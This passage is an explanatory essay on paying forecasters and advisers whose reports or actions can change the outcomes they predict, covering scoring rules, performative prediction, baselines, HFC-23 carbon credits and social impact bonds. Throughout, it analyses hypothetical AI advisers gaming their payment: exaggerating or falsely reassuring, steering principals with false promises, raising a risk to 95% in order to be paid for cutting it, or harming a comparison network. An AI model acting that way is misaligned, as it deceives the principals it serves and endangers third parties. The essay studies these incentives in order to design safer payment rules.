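Nobody may short-sell the project, that is, hold a position that gains value when the project does badly. In a prediction market, someone who owns shares that pay out if a harm occurs might cause that harm. An adviser that could short-sell the project wouldn't have to cause the harm itself, because it could recommend a bad action for the principal to carry out.

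The principal also can't pay for information according to how far it moves the forecast, although paying this way is one of the main attractions of a prediction market. Suppose one adviser reports that the pump planned for a flood works, leaving a 10% risk. In another case, an adviser reports that the planned pump is broken but that a spare will work equally well. The second report may prevent a disaster and the first changes nothing, yet both advisers earn 0.405 under the rule above, because each expects a 10% risk once the principal has heard the report.

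A bonus for changing the principal's mind would give an adviser with nothing surprising to report a reason to make something up. Without such a bonus, the principal has to pay every adviser, even those who know nothing useful.

The only way Oesterheld and Conitzer see to pay more for better information is to set the price before anyone knows what the information says. If access to an inspector's findings would lower the risk from 30% to 10% on average, and the harm would cost $1 million, access is worth $200,000. The principal can then give the inspector more shares than it gives someone whose findings are worth $5,000. This encourages advisers to become well informed, but the principal has to judge in advance how much each is likely to know.

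The restrictions don't apply to an expert whose report can no longer change the decision. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one of two experts sometimes knows for certain which action is best. When that expert names the action, the principal takes it and pays the other expert a plain Brier score for predicting the result. This is safe if the other expert can only advise, but one that can also influence the event could still profit by making the result more predictable.

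Even with proper rules, honesty in a group is only an equilibrium, meaning that each expert does best by being honest if the others are honest too. A principal could also get forecasts for every action by sometimes choosing an action at random or by scoring advisers against each other, but neither method pays advisers in shares.

### A small accuracy payment on top

Boeken and colleagues propose a way to partly overcome the limit on what a principal can learn. They begin by paying the adviser the utility the principal obtains, which is equivalent to one full share. They prove that this makes honest forecasting optimal if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast and the forecast affects the outcome only through that action. But many false forecasts would lead to the same action and so earn the same amount.

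To reward the honest one, they add an accuracy score. Suppose the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. It can then pay

utility obtained + Δ × accuracy score,

where the accuracy score is strictly proper and lies between 0 and 1. Steering the principal to a worse action costs the adviser more than Δ in utility and can gain it at most Δ in accuracy, so the adviser never does it. Once the best action is settled, only the accuracy score depends on the forecast for that action, and honesty earns the most.

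In the network example, suppose the company can upgrade its system while it is running, with a 70% chance of no outage, a 25% chance of a short one and a 5% chance of a long one. It can also shut the system down for the upgrade, which is certain to cause a short outage. The expected utility is 0.925 for the live upgrade and 0.90 for the shutdown. An honest adviser's expected accuracy score, using the multi-outcome Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.7775 for the live upgrade and 1 for the shutdown. If the company paid the utility plus the full accuracy score, the adviser would expect 1.70 from the live upgrade and 1.90 from the shutdown, so it would recommend the shutdown. If the company instead multiplies the accuracy score by Δ = 0.02, the adviser expects about 0.941 from the live upgrade and 0.920 from the shutdown, so it recommends the live upgrade.

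The company now also pays for accuracy in the details of the forecast. If the adviser instead forecast a 92.5% chance of no outage and a 7.5% chance of a long one, its forecast would imply the same expected utility, so it would lose nothing if paid only in shares. Under this scheme it loses about 0.0011, or $1,100 on a $1 million contract. That is enough to get an accurate report from an adviser that already knows the answer, but it won't pay for much research into how long outages are likely to last.

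For a single harm, paying one full share plus Δ times the Brier reward is the no-harm bonus rule with the accuracy part scaled down. A bonus of 1 is safe even with the whole Brier reward, so Δ can be as large as 1 however close the options are.

With more outcomes, the principal has to know the size of the gap between the actions without knowing which action is better. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this is possible for high-risk, high-reward choices such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. Suppose half of all patients with a disease survive without surgery, and a test that only the surgeon can interpret shows whether surgery would raise survival to 80% or lower it to 20%. The two choices differ by 0.3 in either case. A hospital that values only survival could therefore safely pay the surgeon an accuracy score of up to nearly 0.3, for example for forecasts of complications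 and the length of the hospital stay.

But if the surgeon's estimates can take any value, surgery will make almost no difference for some patients. Advice often matters most for these patients, and they have no gap to rely on. A reservoir manager who can lower the water by any amount has no gap either, because two neighbouring levels can be almost equally good.

If the principal gets the gap wrong, the adviser may recommend a worse action, but only if the accuracy score makes up for the lost utility, and it can make up for at most Δ. The reservoir's owner can therefore set Δ to the largest loss it is willing to accept. With Δ = 0.01, poor advice prompted by the accuracy score lowers expected utility by at most 0.01, or $10,000 if a unit of utility is worth $1 million.

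## Warnings that change the risk they describe

A forecaster paid the Brier reward with a no-harm bonus reports honestly as long as the report does not change the risk. So does an adviser paid in shares, because payment in shares is the same rule in another form. If publishing a warning lowers the risk, both have a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance of a blackout each hot afternoon, and people who read the forecast use less power. The forecaster has no access to the grid, so it can affect the risk only through the figure it publishes. Without a warning the chance of a blackout is 60%, and a warning of p leaves a risk of

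r = 0.6 − 0.4p.

A warning of 100% therefore cuts the risk to 20%. Only one report stays accurate after people react to it. Setting r equal to p gives 1.4p = 0.6, so that report is about 43%. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after releasing it.

With a bonus of B, the forecaster expects

1 − (p − r)² − r(1 − r) + B(1 − r).

When the risk was fixed, the report p affected the expected payment only through (p − r)². Now r depends on p, so the report affects every term. Substituting for r gives an expected payment of 0.4 + 1.6p − 1.8p² + B(0.4 + 0.4p), which is highest at p = (4 + B)/9, or at p = 100% if B is 5 or more.

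| Bonus B | Best report | Risk that follows | Gain over the accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 42% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 56% | 38% | 0.029 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0.102 |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 0.588 |

Even the plain Brier reward makes the forecast slightly inaccurate, because a risk further from 50% is easier to predict. With a bonus of B = 1, the smallest that is safe against every acting forecaster, the reported risk is 18 percentage points too high. With B = 5, the forecaster reports that a blackout is certain when the risk is 20%.

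The accurate report earns less than a slightly exaggerated one because small errors barely reduce the forecaster's pay. Starting from 43% with B = 1, raising the reported risk by one point reduces pay by about 0.0002 through lost accuracy. It also lowers the actual risk by 0.4 points, which adds about 0.0046. Any safe rule that pays more at lower risks creates this incentive to exaggerate when warnings reduce the risk.

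Paying more for accuracy does not solve the problem, because a safe bonus has to grow in proportion to the accuracy payment. If the principal multiplies the Brier reward by 25 and leaves the bonus at 1, the forecaster's best report drops to 45%, but the bonus is too small to be safe. The system that can leave a risk at 30%, cut it to 10% or raise it to 95% would then earn 23.86 from raising it and 23.65 from cutting it. Increasing the bonus to 25 makes it safe, but the forecaster reports 56% again, because only the ratio of the two payments matters.

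### Who gains from the exaggeration

The case for tolerating exaggeration is that it prevents blackouts. The risk of a blackout is 43% with the accurate report and 38% with the exaggerated report that B = 1 produces. Suppose the cost of using less power rises in proportion to the warning. If a full response costs less than 40% of the damage from a blackout, all the extra caution is worth its cost, and the exaggerated warning does more good than the accurate one. If a full response costs more than that, the exaggeration still prevents some blackouts but leaves people worse off overall. The bonus is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the cost of the precautions.

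The benefit may not last, because people can learn to discount the forecasts. Suppose they do so until their beliefs match how often blackouts happen, and they respond to those beliefs instead of the published figures. With B = 1, the forecaster eventually settles on reporting 56%, readers discount this by about a quarter and believe 43%, and the risk is 43%, so the entire benefit is lost. Published figures are still too high, so a newcomer who takes them literally overestimates the danger.

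Experienced readers can correct for a stable exaggeration, but not for the kind a large bonus produces. With B = 5, the forecaster reports 100% whether the risk without a warning would be 60% or 90%, so readers cannot tell which it is.

### Rain that does not come

Weather forecasters can't make it rain, so we can't use their records to test this mechanism directly. But we can use them to study the simpler question of whether people shift the probabilities they report when one kind of mistake is worse for them than another.

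The best-known numbers come from *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), which checked about 169,000 of the US broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged a 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained 18.0% of the time. From April to September the gap was wider, at 26.2% against 17.6%.

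The popular explanation is that forecasters overstate the chance of rain to avoid blame. In a 2012 book, which a reader quotes at length on Econlib (2014), the statistician Nate Silver argues that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat an unexpectedly sunny day as a bonus. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told him that if the forecast "has zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble." Silver also describes a Kansas City meteorologist whose forecasts of a 100% chance of rain were wrong about a third of the time. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) likewise calls the bias a deliberate safeguard against irritated viewers. Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us* gives a slightly different motive, which is that nobody pays attention to a 10% chance, so forecasters mark it up to 20%.

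A simple version of the blame story doesn't fit the data. Suppose a forecaster minimises squared error but suffers w times as much for error when it rains as when it stays dry. With a belief of q, the best report is

wq/(wq + 1 − q).

For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5.5% to report 20%, w has to be about 4.3. With the same w, a forecaster who believes 40% would report 74%. But Bickel and Kim found that The Weather Channel's near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Blame could still explain the pattern if viewers mind unexpected rain only when the forecast sounded dry.

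Bickel and Kim suggest another cause. The channel's forecasters edited descriptions, not the probabilities themselves. If they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", software adjusted the probability to match. Anything under 30% counted as dry, and the software seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. Forecasts made eight days ahead, which people rarely changed, were 5.2 points too high on average, the same as same-day forecasts. So at least some of the overestimate of rain came from the software, not from forecasters trying to avoid annoying viewers.

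The bias also looks much smaller in later data. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed 12.8 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were 3.2 points too high in the cooler half of the year and 0.6 in the warmer half, and its forecasts three to seven days ahead were too low. In regional tables for the same period, rain followed 16% of its 20% forecasts in Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *TWC West* (2011) and 17% in their *TWC Southeast* (2011). But the 5.5% came from same-day forecasts, which those tables leave out.

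The National Weather Service, a government agency with no advertisers, instead understated the chance of rain. Its three-day forecasts for the warmer months gave an average chance of 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because the service usually doesn't display a 10% chance, and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as zero.

There is even less evidence that users learn to discount exaggerated forecasts. A cyclist commenting on Cook (2012), *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy*, ignores any chance of rain up to 60%, which is far more than the measured bias would justify. Bickel and colleagues think most people take the figures at face value and few would know how to correct them. If they are right, an exaggerated warning could keep working, and keep misleading people, for a long time.

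### Why accurate reports rarely pay best

The blackout forecaster's error is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasters whose reports can shift the probabilities in any way, without assuming that warnings reduce harm. If the risk changes without jumps as the report changes, there is at least one fixed point, a report that matches the risk it produces. If the risk always moves by less than the report does, there is exactly one. Even then, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point other than 0% or 100%, they can construct a relationship between report and risk under which some inaccurate report earns more than the accurate one.

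They also show that such cases are typical. If the risk's response to the report is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth responses, the chance that the best report is accurate is zero, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. An accurate report can be best only where a small change in it has no effect on the risk, or where the forecaster doesn't care which way the risk moves. Under the plain Brier reward, the forecaster is indifferent only at 50%.

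The size of the error follows from three quantities. For a single harm, the best report satisfies

p − r = (slope of the response) × (slope of G) / (curvature of G),

unless it is 0% or 100%. Here G is again the best expected payment at each level of risk, and its curvature is how fast its slope changes. The blackout response has a slope of −0.4. With B = 1, G has a slope of 2p − 2 and a curvature of 2, so the error is 0.4(1 − p), which is 18 points at a report of 56%.

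Oesterheld and colleagues derive a general upper limit on the error from this relation. Under the plain Brier reward, the error is at most the forecaster's influence (the steepest slope of the response) times the distance between the report and 50%. An influence of 0.4 therefore allows an error of up to 20 points. With the full bonus, the relevant distance is between the report and 100%, which doubles the limit to 40 points.

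The bonus can also lead to false reassurance. Under the plain Brier reward, the newspaper AI that forecasts a bank run can expect to earn 0.91 with an accurate report of 10% or 90%. By Oesterheld and colleagues' formula for how readers react, an inaccurate report of 100% produces a 94.6% risk and earns more, with an expected reward of 0.946. With the full bonus, the AI does best by reporting about 2%, which produces a risk of about 8%. The bonus stops the AI from causing a run with its forecast, but it also leads the AI to tell depositors that the risk is about a quarter of its actual size.

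Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the size of these errors by simulating two-outcome forecasts that move the risk towards the predicted probability, with an influence between 0 and 1. For influences up to 0.5, the worst errors under the Brier score exactly matched their limit. Above 0.5 the errors shrank, because when the risk follows the forecast almost perfectly, almost any forecast is nearly accurate. The simulations do not cover warnings that lower the risk, as the blackout forecast does.

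They then generated 1,000 random responses with five possible outcomes and got results for 948 of them. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared errors over all five probabilities. The average was 0.100, the error of a forecast that puts one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The reports were further from the fixed point, the nearest thing to an honest answer, with an average distance of 0.152. The correlation between influence and error was only 0.31, and the position of the fixed point mattered more. Random responses are weak evidence of how strongly real readers react, so these figures show that sizeable errors are easy to produce, but not that they are common in practice.

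Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market settles close to a fixed point if it has many traders who each have little influence on the price, since no trader then gains much by using the price to change the outcome. Some ways of training an AI forecaster also lead to fixed points, because they adjust the forecast without accounting for its effect on the risk.

### Sharper curves, for two outcomes only

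Multiplying the accuracy payment fails because it scales the slope and curvature of G by the same factor. A rule with a different shape can do better. Suppose G(q) = e^(−40q), up to a constant factor. Its slope is always one fortieth the size of its curvature, so the blackout forecaster's error is 0.4/40, or one percentage point. It reports 43.6%, and the risk is 42.6%. G also decreases over the whole range from no risk to certain harm, so the rule is safe against a forecaster that can act, and it needs no separate bonus.

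Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules of this kind to prove that, when there are only two possible outcomes, a principal can make the error as small as it likes. The principal only has to know an upper limit on the forecaster's influence.

Under this rule, however, a one-point mistake costs the forecaster about 160,000 times as much when the risk is 10% as when it is 40%. If the mistake costs one cent at 40%, it costs about $1,600 at 10%. No human forecaster would take equal care over both, and an AI model trained on such a score might become much worse at the probabilities where little is at stake. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees a small error must have stakes that vary enormously across the range of probabilities, and that the variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

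Even this expensive remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. A forecast of a single harm is one probability, so it varies along a line, and a curve can bend sharply enough at every point on that line. With more outcomes the forecast can vary in several directions, and no surface can bend sharply enough in all of them at once. When the influence is small, the principal has to accept an error at least proportional to it, whatever proper rule it picks. A company faces this problem if it wants separate probabilities for no outage, a short one and a long one. It could use the two-outcome remedy by asking only whether there will be an outage, but it would then learn nothing about the length.

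### Fining the forecaster for misreporting

A principal could instead investigate forecasts and punish forecasters for bad ones. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* models an audit that is more likely to catch a forecaster the further its report is from the true probability. A forecaster that fails the audit pays a fine of c.

The paper covers two ways a forecast can change an event's probability. Under "drift", the probability moves towards the forecast, as when a prediction of inflation makes people buy early. Under "reversion", an extreme forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. In both cases, for every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, no fine is large enough to make the honest report exactly optimal, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. As before, this is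 because the expected fine for a report close to the truth is tiny, and smaller than the gain from nudging the event.

A large fine brings the forecaster's best report close to the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 30% and the event's probability drifts halfway from there towards the report. If the chance of failing the audit is the square of the misreport, the best report under the Brier score is 0.3 − 0.1/c, where c is the fine. A fine of 1 gives a report of 20%, and a fine of 10 gives 29%. When the true probability is below 50%, drift makes reports too low and reversion makes them too high, so a principal who doesn't know how people will react can't tell which way to correct the reports.

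In the paper's solution, the principal drops the scoring rule, pays a flat salary and relies on the audit alone. The forecaster then maximises its income by minimising the expected fine, which it does by telling the truth. A flat salary gives a forecaster that can also act no reason to cause harm, but no reason to prevent it either.

Keeping the bonus and adding a fine might do both. In the blackout example with B = 1, suppose the expected fine is ten times the squared gap between the reported risk and the risk that follows the report. The best report then falls from 56% to 44%. Unlike a larger Brier reward, this fine doesn't require a larger bonus, because a forecaster that causes a blackout and predicts it is no more accurate than one that prevents a blackout and predicts there won't be one. The auditor would have to judge the report by what the forecaster could know at the time. Otherwise,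 a forecaster that warned of a 95% risk and then found a way to remove it would pay a heavy fine for removing it.

All of this assumes an auditor who can work out the true probability, and a principal with such an auditor hardly needs a forecaster. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* acknowledges that a false forecast may look just as plausible as a true one. Investigators can subpoena a bank's documents to find out what its economists believed, but the paper does not explain how to penalize an algorithm for a false forecast. It is also unclear which probability the auditor should treat as true. The paper uses the probability before the forecast has any effect, which is 60% for the blackout. But announcing 60% would reduce the risk to 36%, so an auditor using that standard would penalize the one forecast that matches the risk after it is announced.

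### Forecasting the response as well

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In their simplified version, cases are always low with distancing and always high without it. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. The blackout forecaster avoids this problem only because its readers' response increases gradually with the forecast.

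A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one forecast for each response. An epidemic forecaster can say that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements stay true whatever the government decides. The blackout forecaster could publish a 60% risk if nobody saves power and a 20% risk if everybody does. Climate scientists already forecast temperatures this way, for several levels of emissions. Boeken and colleagues note that Covid-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland instead kept their horizons so short that new policies would hardly affect the numbers.

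Forecasts of this kind work only if publishing them affects the event only through the named response. If the blackout warning also made people rush to charge their cars, the risk at each level of saving would again depend on the warning. Boeken and colleagues prove that whenever such a second route is possible and the forecaster can assume nothing more about it, there may be no correct forecast.

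Even when a correct forecast is available, a false one can earn the forecaster more. Boeken and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for a principal who receives a forecast for each possible action, takes one action and scores only the forecast for that action. They assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The principal may choose the action by any fixed rule, or by any lottery that gives every action some chance. The theorem applies to scoring rules under which an honest forecast of a hard-to-predict outcome earns less than some false forecast of an easier one, which in turn earns less than the honest forecast of that easier outcome. For any such scoring rule, there is a way of responding to forecasts under which a forecast that is wrong about the action taken earns more than every correct one.

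The council that reinforces a dam only if its adviser promises it cannot then fail shows how little this requires. The adviser's expected Brier reward was 0.75 for honesty about the unreinforced dam and 0.90 for the false promise. Honesty about the reinforced dam would earn 0.91, but the council reinforces the dam only after the false promise. Adding the full no-harm bonus raises these rewards to 1.25, 1.80 and 1.81, so the adviser still gains by making the false promise. The theorem would not apply to a flat fee, but a flat fee would give the adviser no reason to forecast well.

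It also does not help if the council leaves part of the decision to chance. Suppose it reinforces the dam with 75% probability after the false promise and 25% after an honest report. Under the Brier reward, the adviser expects about 0.86 from the false promise and 0.79 from an honest report.

The theorem rules out a payment that works for every possible response, which is a demanding standard. Boeken and colleagues get round it in two ways. One is to score the report against an estimate of the risk it produced. The other is to assume that the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, which makes a payment in shares plus a small accuracy score work. A single principal can commit to that rule in advance, but the thousands of households that read a blackout warning cannot.

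## Paying for harm prevented below a baseline

A principal who pays a forecaster whenever no harm occurs is mostly paying for outcomes that would have happened anyway. Most dams don't fail in most years, whoever looks after them. Under the full bonus rule with an entry fee, a forecaster facing a risk of q expects a profit of (1 − q)² as a fraction of the contract's value. On a $1 million contract with a 5% risk, it expects $902,500 for doing nothing, and removing the risk altogether adds only $97,500.

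A principal who knew that the risk was 5% could raise the fee by $902,500, so that the forecaster would profit only by reducing the risk. But the same fee would deter a forecaster that could cut a 30% risk to 10%, because that forecaster would expect to lose $92,500 even after making the cut. To set the right fee, the principal needs a baseline, the amount of harm that would occur if the forecaster did not intervene.

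The principal can also use the baseline directly and pay the forecaster b − y, where b is the baseline risk and y is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 otherwise. With b at 5%, this is the same bet traders made when they sold the insurer harm shares at 5 cents. If the harm would cost $1 million and the payment is multiplied by that amount, the forecaster receives $50,000 if the harm doesn't occur and owes $950,000 if it does. Its expected payment is therefore zero if it leaves the risk at 5% and $50,000 if it removes the risk.

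This is much cheaper than the bonus, but the forecaster has to be able to pay $950,000. If it can't owe money, it expects $47,500 for doing nothing and $50,000 for removing the risk. Prevention then earns it only $2,500 more, and the principal is again paying for luck.

If the forecaster can't influence the baseline b and can cover its losses, an error in b doesn't change its reward for reducing the risk. It earns $10,000 for each percentage point it takes off the risk, whether b is 5% or 50%. A baseline that the forecaster can influence is a more serious problem.

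### Asking the forecaster for the baseline

The forecaster often knows more than anyone else about the risk, so a principal might ask it to state the baseline. If it states b and is paid b − y, its expected pay is b − q. Every point it adds to b adds a point to its pay, so it states 100%. The system in the running example would then cut the risk from 30% to 10% and expect to be paid 0.90 for a reduction of 0.20.

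Scoring the stated baseline for accuracy doesn't help, because once the forecaster has acted, the outcome depends only on the risk it left behind. Suppose the principal adds a Brier reward for the baseline and pays

(b − y) + 1 − (b − y)².

For a final risk of q, the best baseline to state is q plus 50 percentage points, capped at 100%. The system still does best by cutting the risk to 10% and stating a baseline of 60%. It would state 60% even if the risk had started at 15% or 80% instead of 30%, because the original risk doesn't enter the calculation.

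The principal can check a baseline only when the forecaster doesn't act. If the harm could happen on any day, the principal could ask for a baseline every morning, then stop the forecaster from acting on one randomly chosen day in ten and score the baseline on those days. But a higher stated baseline would still raise the forecaster's pay on the other nine. To limit the exaggeration to one percentage point, the Brier reward would have to be 450 times the payment for each unit of harm prevented.

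A simpler method ignores what the system states and uses the frequency of harm on the locked-out days as the baseline. The system could then gain by leaving behind damage that makes those days worse. A baseline taken from past records has the same weakness if the system could influence events while the principal was collecting the records.

### Factories that destroyed their own waste

The United Nations ran into this problem with the Clean Development Mechanism, which lets projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and sell them to polluters in richer countries. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate so strongly that destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

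Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked at over €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, had warned of the consequences in 2004, calculating that at $5 a credit, a kilogram of refrigerant that cost $1.70 to make would have a net cost of −$0.41. A factory could then profit by making refrigerant even if nobody bought it. By 2011, 19 projects had received 288 million credits, about half of all credits issued under the mechanism, according to the campaign group CDM Watch (2011).

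The UN's rules limited the credits. For most plants, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016), regulators set the limit by multiplying the highest annual output of refrigerant in the years up to 2004 by the lowest ratio of waste gas to refrigerant, or by 3% if that was lower. But the UN had announced the programme in 2003, so managers had at least a year to raise output or waste before the baseline period ended. Afterwards, a plant had reason to produce up to its limits.

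The most direct evidence that plants responded to the payments comes from comparing the same plants at different times. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. According to the EIA, an environmental campaign group, two plants lowered their waste ratio while they could earn no credits and raised it when credits became available again. A third stopped making refrigerant until it could earn credits again. At many plants, output exactly matched the amount that qualified for credits, which demand for refrigerant is unlikely to explain. However, the clearest reversals come from only a few plants.

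Without credits, a plant has a reason to reduce this waste. The UN's CDM Methodology Panel noted that a plant with a lower waste ratio loses less fluorine. The credits were worth more than the fluorine saved.

Two Russian plants in a related UN scheme went further. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined their output of these two potent greenhouse gases. The plants' waste gas rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that output of their main product did not rise to match, so ordinary business growth doesn't explain the increase. National governments regulated 97% of the scheme's projects, according to Climate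 Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. Those governments may have had little reason to turn away foreign income.

It is harder to tell whether the Clean Development Mechanism's HFC-23 projects raised emissions overall. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013. The plants received credits for destroying 41,527 tonnes of HFC-23. They earned some of those credits without making a real reduction, but they also made reductions that earned no credit, because their baselines stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew. The net effect depends on how much HFC-23 the plants would have released without the scheme.

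| Assumed emissions without credits | Credited but not real (tonnes) | Real but not credited (tonnes) | Net change in emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues think a net effect near zero is most likely, and conclude that critics who looked only at the excess credits exaggerated the damage. Across the three cases, the net effect ranges from an increase equivalent to about 118 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to a decrease of 503 million. Even in the intermediate case, about one credit in seven paid for no reduction. That case rests on one expert's view of how fast a typical plant would have grown, since nobody could observe the baseline even with years of production records.

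Knowing the baseline might not have been enough either. Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's paper, describes a game between a developer and the board that issues credits. Suppose a new factory would emit 100 tonnes, or 10 with a filter, while the developer's next-best project would emit 5. The board knows all this and announces that it will not pay for the filter. But once the factory exists, the board has to choose between 100 tonnes and 10, so it pays. The developer foresees this and builds the factory. Playing the game repeatedly doesn't help, because a developer who always builds gets the best possible result every time.

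The system in the running example could do the same by raising the risk to 95% and then offering to cut it to 10% for a fee. A principal can resist only if it can commit in advance to refusing. The UN partly managed this by barring plants from the scheme if they had operated for less than three years of the baseline period. Munnings and colleagues therefore reject the popular belief that the scheme encouraged companies to build new HCFC-22 plants. But the rule did not stop existing plants from adjusting their output.

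The UN later based credits on a waste ratio of 1%, which a plant could not raise by producing more waste. According to a campaigners' press release on PR Newswire, this cut the credits by two-thirds but did not apply to current crediting periods. A deliberately low baseline suited HFC-23 because destroying the gas was so cheap that plants still made money. If prevention costs nearly as much as it earns, a low baseline makes it unprofitable and the forecaster quits.

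Calel suggests that an international fund could instead pay for such reductions directly. The equipment costs about $13.6 million per plant, according to Munnings and colleagues.

### Prisoners and comparison groups

A principal can measure what happens to similar people whom the provider doesn't serve, instead of relying on the provider's own history. Social impact bonds often work this way. Investors pay for a social programme, and a government repays them only if an independent evaluator finds that the programme worked.

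The first such bond, launched in 2010, paid for mentoring and other support for men leaving Peterborough prison in England after sentences of less than a year. Investors would get their money back with a return if reconvictions fell by 10% in any one group of about 1,000 men or by 7.5% overall. The Ministry of Justice chose to compare the men with prisoners released elsewhere at the same time, so that changes in sentencing policy or the economy would affect both groups.

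Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014), in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, matched 936 men released from Peterborough prison with 9,360 men from other prisons by age, ethnicity and criminal history, without seeing who had been reconvicted. In the year after release, the Peterborough men averaged 1.42 reconvictions and the matched men 1.55. The difference of 8.4% fell short of the 10% target by about 23 reconvictions, so investors received no early payment. A second group of Peterborough men had 9.7% fewer reconvictions than its comparison group, which brought the overall reduction to 9.0%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*. That was enough to trigger payment. The 17 investors got their capital back plus just over 3% a year, according to Social Finance, which arranged the bond.

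The comparison group removed only some of the effect of luck. In *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, Dorsett (2017) recalculated the first group's result with a slightly different set of prisons and found a reduction of about 7%, with a margin of error from a 17% reduction to a 3% increase. An earlier attempt to replicate the original figure had produced 2.6%. For the second group, two reasonable definitions of the sample gave reductions of 6.7% and 12.7%. These differences are within the range of chance, but under a fixed threshold they can determine whether the full payment is made or none at all.

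If each group's result is as imprecise as Dorsett's estimate for the first group, a programme that cuts reconvictions by 10% will miss a 7.5% target about one time in four, and a programme with no effect will meet it about one time in 50. Both figures assume that, without the programme, the matched groups would have had the same reconviction rate. In a trial run of the comparison on men released in 2008, before the programme existed, the Peterborough men had about 4% fewer reconvictions than their matches. Jolliffe and Hedderman say this may be chance. If it was a lasting difference, it would account for about half of the 8.4% reduction.

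In New York, a bond paid for a behavioural therapy programme for 16- to 18-year-olds held at the Rikers Island jail. The evaluators first tried to assign housing units at random, but the jail moved about 40% of the young people out of their assigned units. *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program* (Parsons, Weiss and Wei, 2016) instead matched those admitted in 2013 with similar young people jailed between 2006 and 2010. It used 19-year-olds, who weren't eligible, to estimate how citywide changes had affected return to jail.

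Young people from the programme's year spent an average of 37.2 days back in jail during the year after release, 13.4% more than the earlier group's 32.8 days. The figure for 19-year-olds also rose, by 8.0%. After adjusting for this, Parsons and colleagues found an increase of 5.1%, which was not statistically significant. The target had been a 10% reduction, so the city paid nothing and the programme closed in 2015.

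The adjustment didn't affect the payment in this case. But if days in jail had fallen by 13% among both 16- to 18-year-olds and 19-year-olds, the adjustment would have kept the city from paying investors for a citywide trend.

According to Goldman Sachs' *What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond*, the bank invested $7.2 million and lost only $1.2 million, a sixth of the total loss, because a charity's guarantee covered the other $6 million.

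The payment schedule also had steep steps. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco lists payments of $4.8 million for a reduction of at least 8.5%, $9.6 million for 10% and $11.7 million for 20%. Raising the measured reduction from 9.9% to 10% would therefore have added $4.8 million, more than twice as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. Rudd, Nicoletti and colleagues (2013), in *Financing Promising Evidence-Based Programs*, report that investors have more confidence when small differences in performance don't determine whether they make or lose money. Smoother payments also reduce the gain from making a small change to the record.

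A comparison group creates a new danger if the forecaster can affect it, because the forecaster can then earn more by harming that group. Suppose the system in the running example earns the difference in risk between the network it protects and a similar one, both starting at 30%. Cutting its own network's risk to 10% earns 0.20, and raising the other network's risk to 95% earns another 0.65. A charity in Peterborough had no practical way to increase reconvictions among thousands of men elsewhere, but an AI system with access to both networks might be able to raise the risk to the other one.

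### When there is only one dam

Comparison groups need many similar cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the annual risk of dam failure from 5% to 1%, an evaluator would need to observe about 280 protected dams and 280 unprotected ones for a year. Rarer failures would require many more dams. If a harm would affect the whole world, there is no separate group to compare with.

Even an ordinary comparison group can disappear. A national reform introduced supervision for all prisoners serving short sentences, and Webster (2017) notes that the Peterborough bond could then no longer be judged against a control group. The Ministry of Justice instead paid a plain fee for the third group of men.

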